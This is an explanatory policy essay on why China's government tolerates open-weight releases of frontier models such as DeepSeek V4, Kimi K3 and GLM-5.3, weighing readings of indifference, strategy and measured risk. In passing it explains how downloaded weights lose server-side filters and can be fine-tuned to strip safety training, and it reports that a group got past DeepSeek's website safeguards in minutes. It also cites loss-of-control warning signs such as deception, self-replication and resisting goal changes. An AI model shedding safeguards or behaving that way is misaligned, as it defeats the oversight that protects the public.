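# What China's tolerance of open-weight AI releases says about its concern over catastrophic risk

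## What open-weight release is and which Chinese models have been released

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) give away their best artificial intelligence (AI) models, or models close to their best, as files that anyone may download, run and alter. The leading American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers. The Chinese government could stop these releases but has let them continue, even as the models have become better at finding software flaws and at other work with dangerous uses. Observers inside and outside China disagree about what to infer from this about the government's concern over an AI catastrophe.

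### Weights, hosted access and open source

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm turns as the model takes in vast amounts of training text, until the model can predict, and then write, humanlike prose. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

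Most users have only hosted access to a model, meaning they reach it through the developer's website, app or programming interface (API) while it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can screen requests and answers, close an account or take the model offline. An open-weight release puts the weights on a public site, after which anyone with enough hardware can run or change the model without asking the developer. Companies often offer both. Moonshot sold hosted access to its Kimi K3 model for eleven days in July 2026 before it published the weights.

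Open-source software comes with what another programmer needs to study and rebuild it, which for an AI model would include the training data and training code as well as the weights. Few developers release all of this, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese models. Someone who downloads only the weights can use and modify the model but cannot reproduce it or check what went into it. Open-weight models are still often called "open source". The Beijing Municipal Government, for example, titled its notice about Kimi K3 *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Webster (2026), a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that "open source" in the speeches of China's leader, Xi Jinping, now also refers to open weights, though the phrase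 is older and broader.

### Why a release cannot be undone

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, says open-weight models "come with no undo button". Once a model's weights are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, people download copies and can keep passing them on even if the developer deletes the original. The developer may publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone switch to it, and it has no record of what people do with the copies they run themselves.

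Some safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as a filter that screens incoming requests for signs of weapons work. These run on the developer's servers and are not in the released file. DeepSeek acknowledged this in a risk policy that it posted on 3 December 2026 and that was gone from its website a day later. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, the company tests every candidate for open release with its service-level guardrails switched off.

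Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to decline certain requests. Anyone who downloads the model gets these safeguards but can remove them. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can change a model's answers at little cost. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Licence terms offer little protection either. They also mention allegations that Chinese military users worked with models from the American company Meta although the licence forbade it.

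The remaining obstacle is hardware. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models need. Webster estimates that the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. But users can rent access instead of buying hardware. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies selling access to the model through one marketplace. Moonshot does not run the filters on an outside company's servers.

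A published model is also a starting point for stronger ones. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026) reported at the launch that the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of complex command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Few people who download a model have Z.ai's methods or computing power, but a government that permits the release of weights also permits others to try to build stronger models from them.

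### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. DeepSeek's policy covered large-scale cyberattacks and any help that lowers the barrier to a chemical or biological weapon, from its design to its spread and use. Open release makes such misuse harder to stop, because a company hosting a model can notice a pattern of requests and cut off an attacker, but it can't do so when the attacker runs the weights on a private machine. The attack still takes skill and resources that the weights don't provide.

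Loss of control means an AI system acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a Beijing News report, summarises DeepSeek's version as a situation in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, with warning signs that include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. A developer that discovers such behaviour in a hosted model can withdraw the model from every user at once, but nobody can withdraw open-weight copies held on thousands of machines, and some of the machines' owners may have removed the safeguards.

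Open release is less closely tied to loss of control than to misuse. A model could escape control inside its developer's own laboratory even if its weights were secret, and DeepSeek argues that openness helps because outsiders can examine how a model behaves. Webster, crediting the Carnegie Endowment analyst Matt Sheehan, notes that when Xi urged better measures against "loss of control" in July 2026, the term had meanings beyond an AI system going rogue.

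### The releases

The current argument began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 surprised investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba started developing its Qwen models well before R1's release, and they have spread more widely. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

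Licences for Chinese open-weight models first became more permissive, then stricter for some flagship models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which both allow almost any use, including commercial resale. DeepSeek used MIT again for V4, which Willison thought was the largest open-weight model at the time (*DeepSeek V4*, 2026). Moonshot's terms for K3 are stricter. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Z.ai's own licence for GLM-5.3 allows commercial use, but a firm with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model as a service to others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). These clauses restrict large hosting businesses but do little to restrict anonymous downloaders.

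| Weights published | Model and developer | Size | Standing against the best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | 671 billion parameters | Comparable to OpenAI's model of early 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 (largest version), Alibaba | 235 billion | An updated version was close behind in user votes in December 2025 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro, DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | "Almost on the frontier", in Willison's phrase |
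| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Moonshot AI conceded |
| 28 August 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | At least 217 gigabytes | Level with the same two models, by Z.ai's account |
| By 5 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Behind Claude Opus 5.5 by 3 or 12 points, depending on the version of the index |

GLM-5.2 comes between V4 and K3 in this sequence. DeepSeek also published updated V4 weights in July and August and a smaller model, V4.1 Flash 1017, in October. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API but went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 Max.

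Two of the releases came with safety measures. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Moonshot said it cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). It released the weights about two weeks after launching the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active at a time determines how much computing it does for each word.

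How close the leading open Chinese models are to the frontier, the highest general capability available at the time, depends on the measure. In August Webster reported a Silicon Valley consensus that they trailed the leading American models by about six months. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on its launch day in October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used composite index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Four days later the index's makers, Artificial Analysis (2026), released a new version that bases 60% of the score on private test sets or held-out answers. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it and Opus 5.5 scored 58.

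Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, which may explain part of the drop. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so some of the drop may reflect a real weakness at those tasks. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash, the best models with public weights that week, scored only 32.

Ordinary users notice a much smaller gap. In the blind votes that IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) tabulated for mid-November, K3.1 Pro was rated 1485 and Google's leading Gemini model 1526. By the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the Gemini model about 56% of the time.

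### Who could stop a release

Webster is certain that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Informal instructions matter because a company with its staff and offices in China can hardly ignore them. Three state bodies have the most obvious formal powers to block a release.

- The Ministry of Commerce administers controls on technology exports, and in October 2026 it proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad, as Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report.
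- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the security assessment and registration of AI services offered to the Chinese public.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, has a more indirect hold on AI companies through industrial policy and the security review of foreign investment.

None of them blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Webster concludes that officials did not see the open distribution of these models as an unacceptable risk. They may have thought the risk was small, thought it was worth taking, or given it little thought. Beijing has the power to block such releases and has chosen not to. What does this tolerance reveal about its concern over catastrophic misuse and loss of control?

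The indifference reading is that a government that took catastrophic AI risk seriously would not let companies publish such models, since they cannot be recalled once released. The strategic reading is that China's industry and its influence abroad gain so much from open release that these gains explain the tolerance, whatever officials think of the risk. The measured-risk reading is that officials do take the risk seriously but have judged the models released so far not dangerous enough to ban.

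## The case that open release shows indifference to catastrophic risk

The indifference reading starts from the Chinese government's tight control over AI. Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to generate content that "subverts state power", and they give the authorities access to training data and parameters. The Cyberspace Administration also requires registration and a security assessment. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes these controls at length. The government already inspects models for political loyalty, and those inspections are an obvious point at which it could also check whether models help people make pathogens or carry out cyberattacks.

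Such a check would matter most for open releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of models on Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed every guardrail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what a developer does before release matters all the more because nobody can recall a released model. What a government does before release matters more for the same reason. Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers, so Beijing would need to instruct only a handful of firms. According to this argument, a government that feared catastrophe would act on open release first.

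Yet Beijing let the releases continue. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also said that AI must always remain under human control. On the indifference reading, that statement is weak evidence of concern because China gave up nothing by making it, especially while its companies still trail the frontier. Stopping K3 would have meant losing attention, customers and goodwill.

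Observers disagree about whether a worried government would have used its power to stop these particular models.

### Who asserts indifference and who is only puzzled

In TIME, Tse (2025), the founder of the AI safety group Concordia AI, rejected a line of thinking that "pervades U.S. policy and tech circles": China doesn't care about AI safety, so why should we? Few people publicly endorse the view in that form, and the closest published statements usually make a narrower claim.

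The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used K3 to argue against American regulation. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the US government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) paraphrases Sacks as replying that K3 is what happens while America builds approval gates that Beijing will never walk through. This forecast rests on the unstated premise that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic risk. It already looks weak, because three months later China's Commerce Ministry drafted its own approval requirement, though for sharing models abroad.

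China hawks in Congress and the think tanks mostly argue that Chinese models threaten the United States, not that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic risk. When two House committee chairmen opened an investigation of Chinese models in April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) described companies that extract capabilities from American models and repackage them without the original safeguards. It left open what officials in Beijing believe. A participant in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* likewise said that people in Washington were worried because the models were Chinese, and that nobody there was pushing to ban open-weight models as such.

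*Red Lines*, one of the more hawkish of these documents, does not allege indifference either. Remler writes that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and calls it an instrument of political control. But he attributes Beijing's eagerness to spread AI to its confidence in that control, because the party expects diffusion to extend its reach. A confident government may still neglect biological weapons, since political controls do little against them, but Remler doesn't make that argument when he explains the party's openness.

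Some China specialists express a milder doubt. In a piece on the association that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) wrote that the motivation to address catastrophic risks "might be limited", in China as elsewhere, because leaders put innovation and growth first. The China Media Project got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's own website in about five minutes, and asked why a country so fixated on regulating AI lags on something so basic. The question is fair, but indifference is not the only possible answer, since regulators may have spent their effort on censorship.

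Confident assertions from either country also warrant caution. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in a Jewish World Review column, argues that unless leaders on both sides can see some of each other's safety work, they will "assume the worst" and picture the other as reckless.

### Dean Ball's surprise

Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, set off the widest argument. In a post praising Kimi K3, he wrote that he was "personally surprised the Chinese state continues to allow" open releases of models this good, given the potential risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its risks, reproduced the post in full in *On Kimi K3* (2026).

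Ball suspected that Beijing's tolerance was "75% explained by strategic blindness/lack of AGI-pilledness". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and to be "AGI-pilled" is to believe that it is coming soon and will change everything. Ball likened the party's outlook to that of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer known for dismissing fears of existential danger. He attributed the other 25% to China's habit of aggressive exporting and its shortage of computing power to run models for customers. That shortage would make open weights partly an unintended result of American chip controls.

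The percentages are a guess, and the post gives no evidence from Chinese officials or documents. Ball also concedes in the post that he himself might be fine with open weights at K3's level of risk. If a well-informed American can knowingly accept that risk, so can a Chinese official, and the official's acceptance doesn't show that he fails to see it.

Ball later supplied the missing premise. He did not think models were yet too dangerous to release, but he expected governments to "have much lower risk tolerance than I have" once they understood the danger. His example was the Trump administration, which had championed open-source AI and then built what he called a de facto licensing regime for frontier models. The inference is that governments that understand the danger become cautious, so Beijing, which has not, must not understand it. This generalises from one government, whose own companies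 had built the most alarming models while Chinese companies were months behind.

The dispute that followed had very little to do with this. Ball had also written that a world dominated by open weights might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good, and had predicted that Washington would discourage people from using Chinese models by creating regulatory risk around them. Scientific American quoted the line about communism. One widely shared reply described the prediction as a plea to remove a cheaper competitor from the American market, and an under secretary of war called Ball the AI industry's "village idiot". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reasonably pointed out that OpenAI sells closed models and faces price pressure from Moonshot and DeepSeek. Ball later said the hostility had made it effectively impossible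 for him to keep writing such posts.

Mowshowitz agreed with only half of the claim about Beijing. He too thought the party "insufficiently AGI pilled", but he believed that Xi and the party recognise serious security problems in frontier models, know that China is behind, and plan to enjoy the benefits of openness until they have to clamp down hard, as they did during Covid. He called this a "highly reasonable strategy" for a country in China's position. He put the chance that people would come to regret K3's release at 10%, and the chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%. Mowshowitz worries about AI catastrophe more than most commentators do, but he would still have expected Beijing to allow the release.

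### Three versions of indifference

"Indifference" covers at least three different states of mind, and they lead to different expectations about what Beijing will do.

The available evidence fits poorly with the idea that Chinese officials don't believe in the risk. If they didn't, they would treat warnings about AI-assisted weapons as foreign hype, produce safety documents mainly for foreign readers, and keep allowing releases even after a demonstration that alarmed everyone else. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) finds growing concern about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body. Those are the views of technical experts and policy advisers, and the leadership may not share them. But The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports private anxiety among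 officials about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it in April 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) also cites a Reuters report from early July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models. Such a meeting suggests that officials think the danger is real, although a fear of American cyberweapons is narrower than a fear of AI catastrophe, and the ministry may have wanted to protect commercial secrets.

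A second possibility is that officials believe in the risk but expect it to harm other people. China would then have strict rules for AI services at home and loose ones for files that foreigners download, and would change course only after Chinese systems or citizens were hurt. The contrast between strict domestic rules and free downloads abroad fits this explanation. So does part of *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 podcast from ChinaTalk, a newsletter that follows Chinese technology policy. ChinaTalk staff writer Lily Ottinger argued that the Chinese state has long collected unknown software flaws, lives with an abundance of them, feels that it has domestic unrest under control and is not worried about North Korean hackers.

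The harm would not stay abroad, however. Ottinger's colleague Irene Zhang replied that hackers constantly break into Chinese government systems and that scam operations in Myanmar want Chinese citizens' personal data. The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, imagined someone with a grudge and a few million dollars publishing the party's secrets. Ottinger thought the embarrassment might come when a cyberattack shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a country such as Pakistan. A pathogen would be even harder to keep on one side of a border. This version is therefore most plausible for ordinary cybercrime and least plausible for the disasters normally called catastrophic. It also implies that Beijing would not bother to control what leaves the country, but the Commerce Ministry's October draft would impose such controls. A defender would have to say that the ministry is trying to keep valuable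 technology at home, not to protect foreigners.

The remaining version of the case, Ball's, is that officials do not expect AI to become powerful enough to pose the danger, at least not soon. Schneider similarly says that Chinese policy documents treat AI as a "normal technology", to be made cheap and exported like any other. Aqib Zakaria, also of ChinaTalk, added that on this view openness and security do not conflict, just as the internet is open and people manage its dangers with good cybersecurity.

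If that is how officials think, they should push for fast adoption, rely on ordinary security rules, fund no crash programme for AGI, and change their minds abruptly once a model does something frightening. Much of this fits the evidence. *An anon asks the question*, an earlier ChinaTalk piece, staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China is racing towards AGI, and concluded that the Skeptic had the better case. Its conclusion, reproduced in the forum compilation *Comprehensive up-to-date resources on the Chinese Communist Party*, was that there was "no clear evidence that senior policymakers believe in short AGI timelines", and that when officials spoke of AI, they more often meant things like industrial automation.

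The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues the opposite. It cites Xi's call to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity". It also finds AGI ambitions in an earlier speech that never used the term, which is a stretch. Even if the foundation is right about the ambition, a leader can want AGI without expecting it to be dangerous in the next year or two.

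This last version has the most support of the three, but it is the least like indifference. An official who thinks dangerous AI is years away may care a great deal about catastrophe and still see no reason to stop K3. That official is wrong about timing, perhaps badly. Like the measured-risk reading, this version implies that controls will arrive when the models become more alarming. Under the measured-risk reading, officials are watching for that moment, while under this one it will surprise them.

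### The missing evaluations

Critics have a more concrete complaint about what Chinese companies publish before they release a model. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, for extra safety testing. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to carry out harmful tasks, as a malicious user would, and measured how dangerous it became. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks, Özcan and colleagues write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability "without presenting comparable evaluations". The two companies may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders had no comparable evaluations to check.

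Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards removed matters because a normal evaluation measures a model that still refuses dangerous requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards, and warns against importing evaluation practices designed for closed models. Without that estimate, a refusal in a demonstration is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from the downloaded file.

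A year later the practice had not obviously improved. Mowshowitz found that Moonshot's launch post for K3 discussed benchmarks at length but barely mentioned risks. He saw no sign of safeguards against misuse in biology, but he was relying on a handful of users' reports from the model's first days. American and British government testers later examined K3 more systematically. After talking with Chinese researchers, Ottinger believed that the labs make their models exactly as safe as the law requires and give safety no further thought. If so, missing evaluations are evidence about the government too, because its rules set the standard the companies meet.

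Still, the comparison with gpt-oss is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. A company may run tests that it does not publish, and DeepSeek's short-lived risk policy of December 2026 did describe testing without the outer guardrails. OpenAI's evaluation followed its own internal framework and no outside body oversaw it, so the episode shows a difference between companies more clearly than one between governments.

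OpenAI's reasoning also depended on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that on a test of practical biological know-how, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Chinese open models were thus part of the baseline that made gpt-oss seem acceptable. Officials in Beijing can use the same reasoning and point to gpt-oss. If each developer treats the last release as the baseline, the risk added by each release looks small while the total keeps rising.

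### Why a failure to ban is weak evidence

The first reply to the indifference argument is that governments permit many things they regard as dangerous. Webster expects Chinese officials to curb open releases only when the risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. If so, officials might have given catastrophic risk great weight and still approved a model that was less capable than the best American models and brought China users around the world.

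Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, writes in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) that the "simplest explanation" for China's tolerance of open releases is that the government follows the risks closely, would act if it measured a serious one, and has not found one in current models. Lambert is unusually relaxed about the danger, since he believes that even an open release of Mythos would have had fairly minor consequences, and he offers no inside evidence that Beijing measures the risks at all. But his explanation covers the same facts as Ball's without assuming that anyone has failed to see the danger.

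Webster goes further and questions whether there is a puzzle at all. He argues that Beijing's decision not to ban open weights is surprising only to someone whose theory of Chinese leaders predicted a ban. He compares people who are surprised to the American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. This is a good reply to Ball, whose surprise rested on a belief about how governments in general behave. It is a weaker reply to someone who argues from China's record of censorship and control, which does give a reason to expect intervention.

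The charge of indifference can also be defended without claiming that a worried government would ban open releases. Large benefits explain why such a government would allow a release, but not why it would do so without finding out what the model can do, since a test costs little and delays the benefits by a few weeks at most. The ChinaTalk writers disagreed about whether Chinese officials find this out. Zakaria did not think that regulators check for cyber or biological capabilities, and saw no system in government for noticing that a new model was different from the last. Zhang accepted that the written rules require no such test, but had heard enough to doubt that the Cyberspace Administration, which is probably in close contact with the labs, is unaware of what a model can do before its release. If Zhang is right, officials knew roughly what they were allowing when K3 was released, but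 if Zakaria is right, they did not, and the charge of indifference has force even if the model proves harmless.

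## The case that open release is an economic and diplomatic strategy

Dean Ball attributed a quarter of Beijing's tolerance to China's export drive and its shortage of computing power. On the strategic reading, gains of this sort explain nearly all of it, so what officials knew or feared about Kimi K3 hardly matters. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, calls Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy". *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes many of the same gains but leaves it an "open question" whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity.

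### The shortage of computing power

An AI company needs chips to train a model and more chips to run it for customers. American export controls keep the best chips out of China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. Liang had some reason to stress the shortage to investors, but estimates of spending also show a large gap. Luong reports that four American technology giants spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. A higher estimate in the same paper puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion, which would cut the ratio from about nine to one to under four to one. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, cites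 an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones.

Open release lets Chinese companies' models run on other companies' chips. A customer who runs Moonshot's K3 through an American host uses none of Moonshot's hardware. Shao and Graylin (2026) write in *Has the AI race shifted*, a Fortune commentary, that Chinese developers have relied on overseas cloud providers to do much of the work of answering users, and have gained worldwide visibility while Western companies pay. The developer gives up some fees, but it could not have served all of those customers itself.

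Outsiders also improve the models by fine-tuning them for particular jobs and shrinking them to run on cheaper machines. Chinese developers can build on one another's work without paying to train a new model from scratch. Luong's example is a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its own R1 model. DeepSeek says this 32-billion-parameter version can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

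The US government can restrict chips, but Cheung and Wang find that it has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, pointed out the gap in June 2026. By July, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries, which could keep American companies from using Chinese models but would not stop anyone else from using them.

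### Chipmakers and users inside China

Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. Engineers have to adapt a model before it runs well on a rival's hardware, which is much easier if they have the weights. Once a company publishes a model, every Chinese chipmaker can tune its products to it, and customers have one less reason to choose Nvidia. Hugging Face (2026) notes in its spring review of open models that Chinese developers now release models with explicit support for domestic chips. Liang told investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage, but he also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity is still limited.

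人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, reports that in June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese computing power. But Meituan could have done so without publishing the model, and a chipmaker could get a model's weights from its developer under a private contract.

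The same objection applies to offline use, which explains why Beijing wants many Chinese organizations to have the weights but not why foreigners should be able to download them. A Chinese ministry or bank that relied on a foreign closed model would send its data abroad, could not inspect the system and might suddenly lose access. A closed Chinese model would solve the first two problems, but its provider could still cut off service. Cheung and Wang argue that government, financial and military users need the weights so that they can run a model with no outside connection and fine-tune it on classified data. They add that Beijing's idea of national security includes economic development and independence from foreign suppliers, so officials can count open weights as a security gain. But an army can get weights privately from a company that hasn't published them.

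Open release helps the thousands of smaller users who would never negotiate a private licence. BOE, which makes display panels, used Chinese open models to build a system that spots microscopic defects on its production lines, according to People's Daily. Luong considers such uses central to China's strategy. Each factory that adopts a model generates industrial data, the data improve the next model, and more factories adopt the improved model. Most of this needs only small models and ordinary chips, which American export controls hardly affect.

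### Prices

Any company with the hardware can sell access to a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Luong notes that the two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI later cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Shao and Graylin report that DeepSeek's V4 Flash still cost 60% less per task than Luna in August and scored one point lower on the index.

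American labs are counting on fees to recover the enormous cost of their data centres. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, a Brookings Institution podcast, Chan (2026) says Chinese models have "something like 90%" of the capabilities of American ones for a fraction of the cost, and thinks they are beginning to challenge the American labs' plan. The 90% figure is a loose estimate, but Chinese models do cost much less.

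It is less clear that Beijing set out to weaken American companies, whose losses may instead be a welcome side effect. Luong traces the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software, and finds that the government also subsidises use. Cheap models also hurt the companies that make them. BOFIT describes the profitability of China's AI industry as weak, because developers who publish their models rely on revenue that may come later from cloud and support services.

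### Adoption abroad

Chinese open models overtook American ones in 2025, but the size of the lead depends on what researchers count. According to The Decoder, the Stanford brief by Meinhardt and colleagues counted all Hugging Face downloads over a year and found China barely ahead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, removes duplicate requests from the site's records and finds a much wider gap among popular new models, as reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models and counts every request for a model's files. In South Korea, a think tank looked at which models local developers had built on, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

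| Period | What the researchers counted | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | All downloads from Hugging Face | 17.1% | 15.8% | The Decoder |
| 2025 | Downloads of popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% | The Decoder |
| November 2023 to March 2026 | Downloads of leading language models | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| January to August 2026 | Base models of 1,845 South Korean releases | 49.3% | 35.9% | Ma |

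The trend is steeper than the totals show. The Chinese share of South Korean releases rose from 1.2% in 2023 to 22% in 2025. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives (modified versions of existing models) in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

Most of these are versions of Qwen. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, and its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, with about 200 more appearing every day. Alibaba put the number at over 300,000 that month, according to Fortune (2026). The counts may differ partly because of definitions, since Hugging Face's March total rose above 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. China's industry ministry claims that Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, a figure 人民日报 cites without explaining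 the method.

Some adopters are public bodies or non-profits. In late 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Qwen, which already covered 119 languages. A non-profit in Uganda used Qwen for a model that handles 68 African languages, according to InternetUA's *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026), which cites Chinese state television.

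Downloads are a poor measure of influence, though. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of people with it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026 and had led the rankings for 29 weeks. They were far behind among the general public when Luong compared web traffic. American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025, and that December ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits to DeepSeek's 451 million. Many people who build AI products have chosen Chinese models, but most people who use those products may never learn which model they run on.

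### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced K3, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement commits WAICO to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Its members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. State news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping describing WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but the UN secretary-general,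 António Guterres, attended the signing.

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier to make loans for building projects in developing countries. They see access to models as WAICO's main offering. Loans take years to negotiate, but anyone can already download the models. Two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Guangming Online, presented such models as a way to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries.

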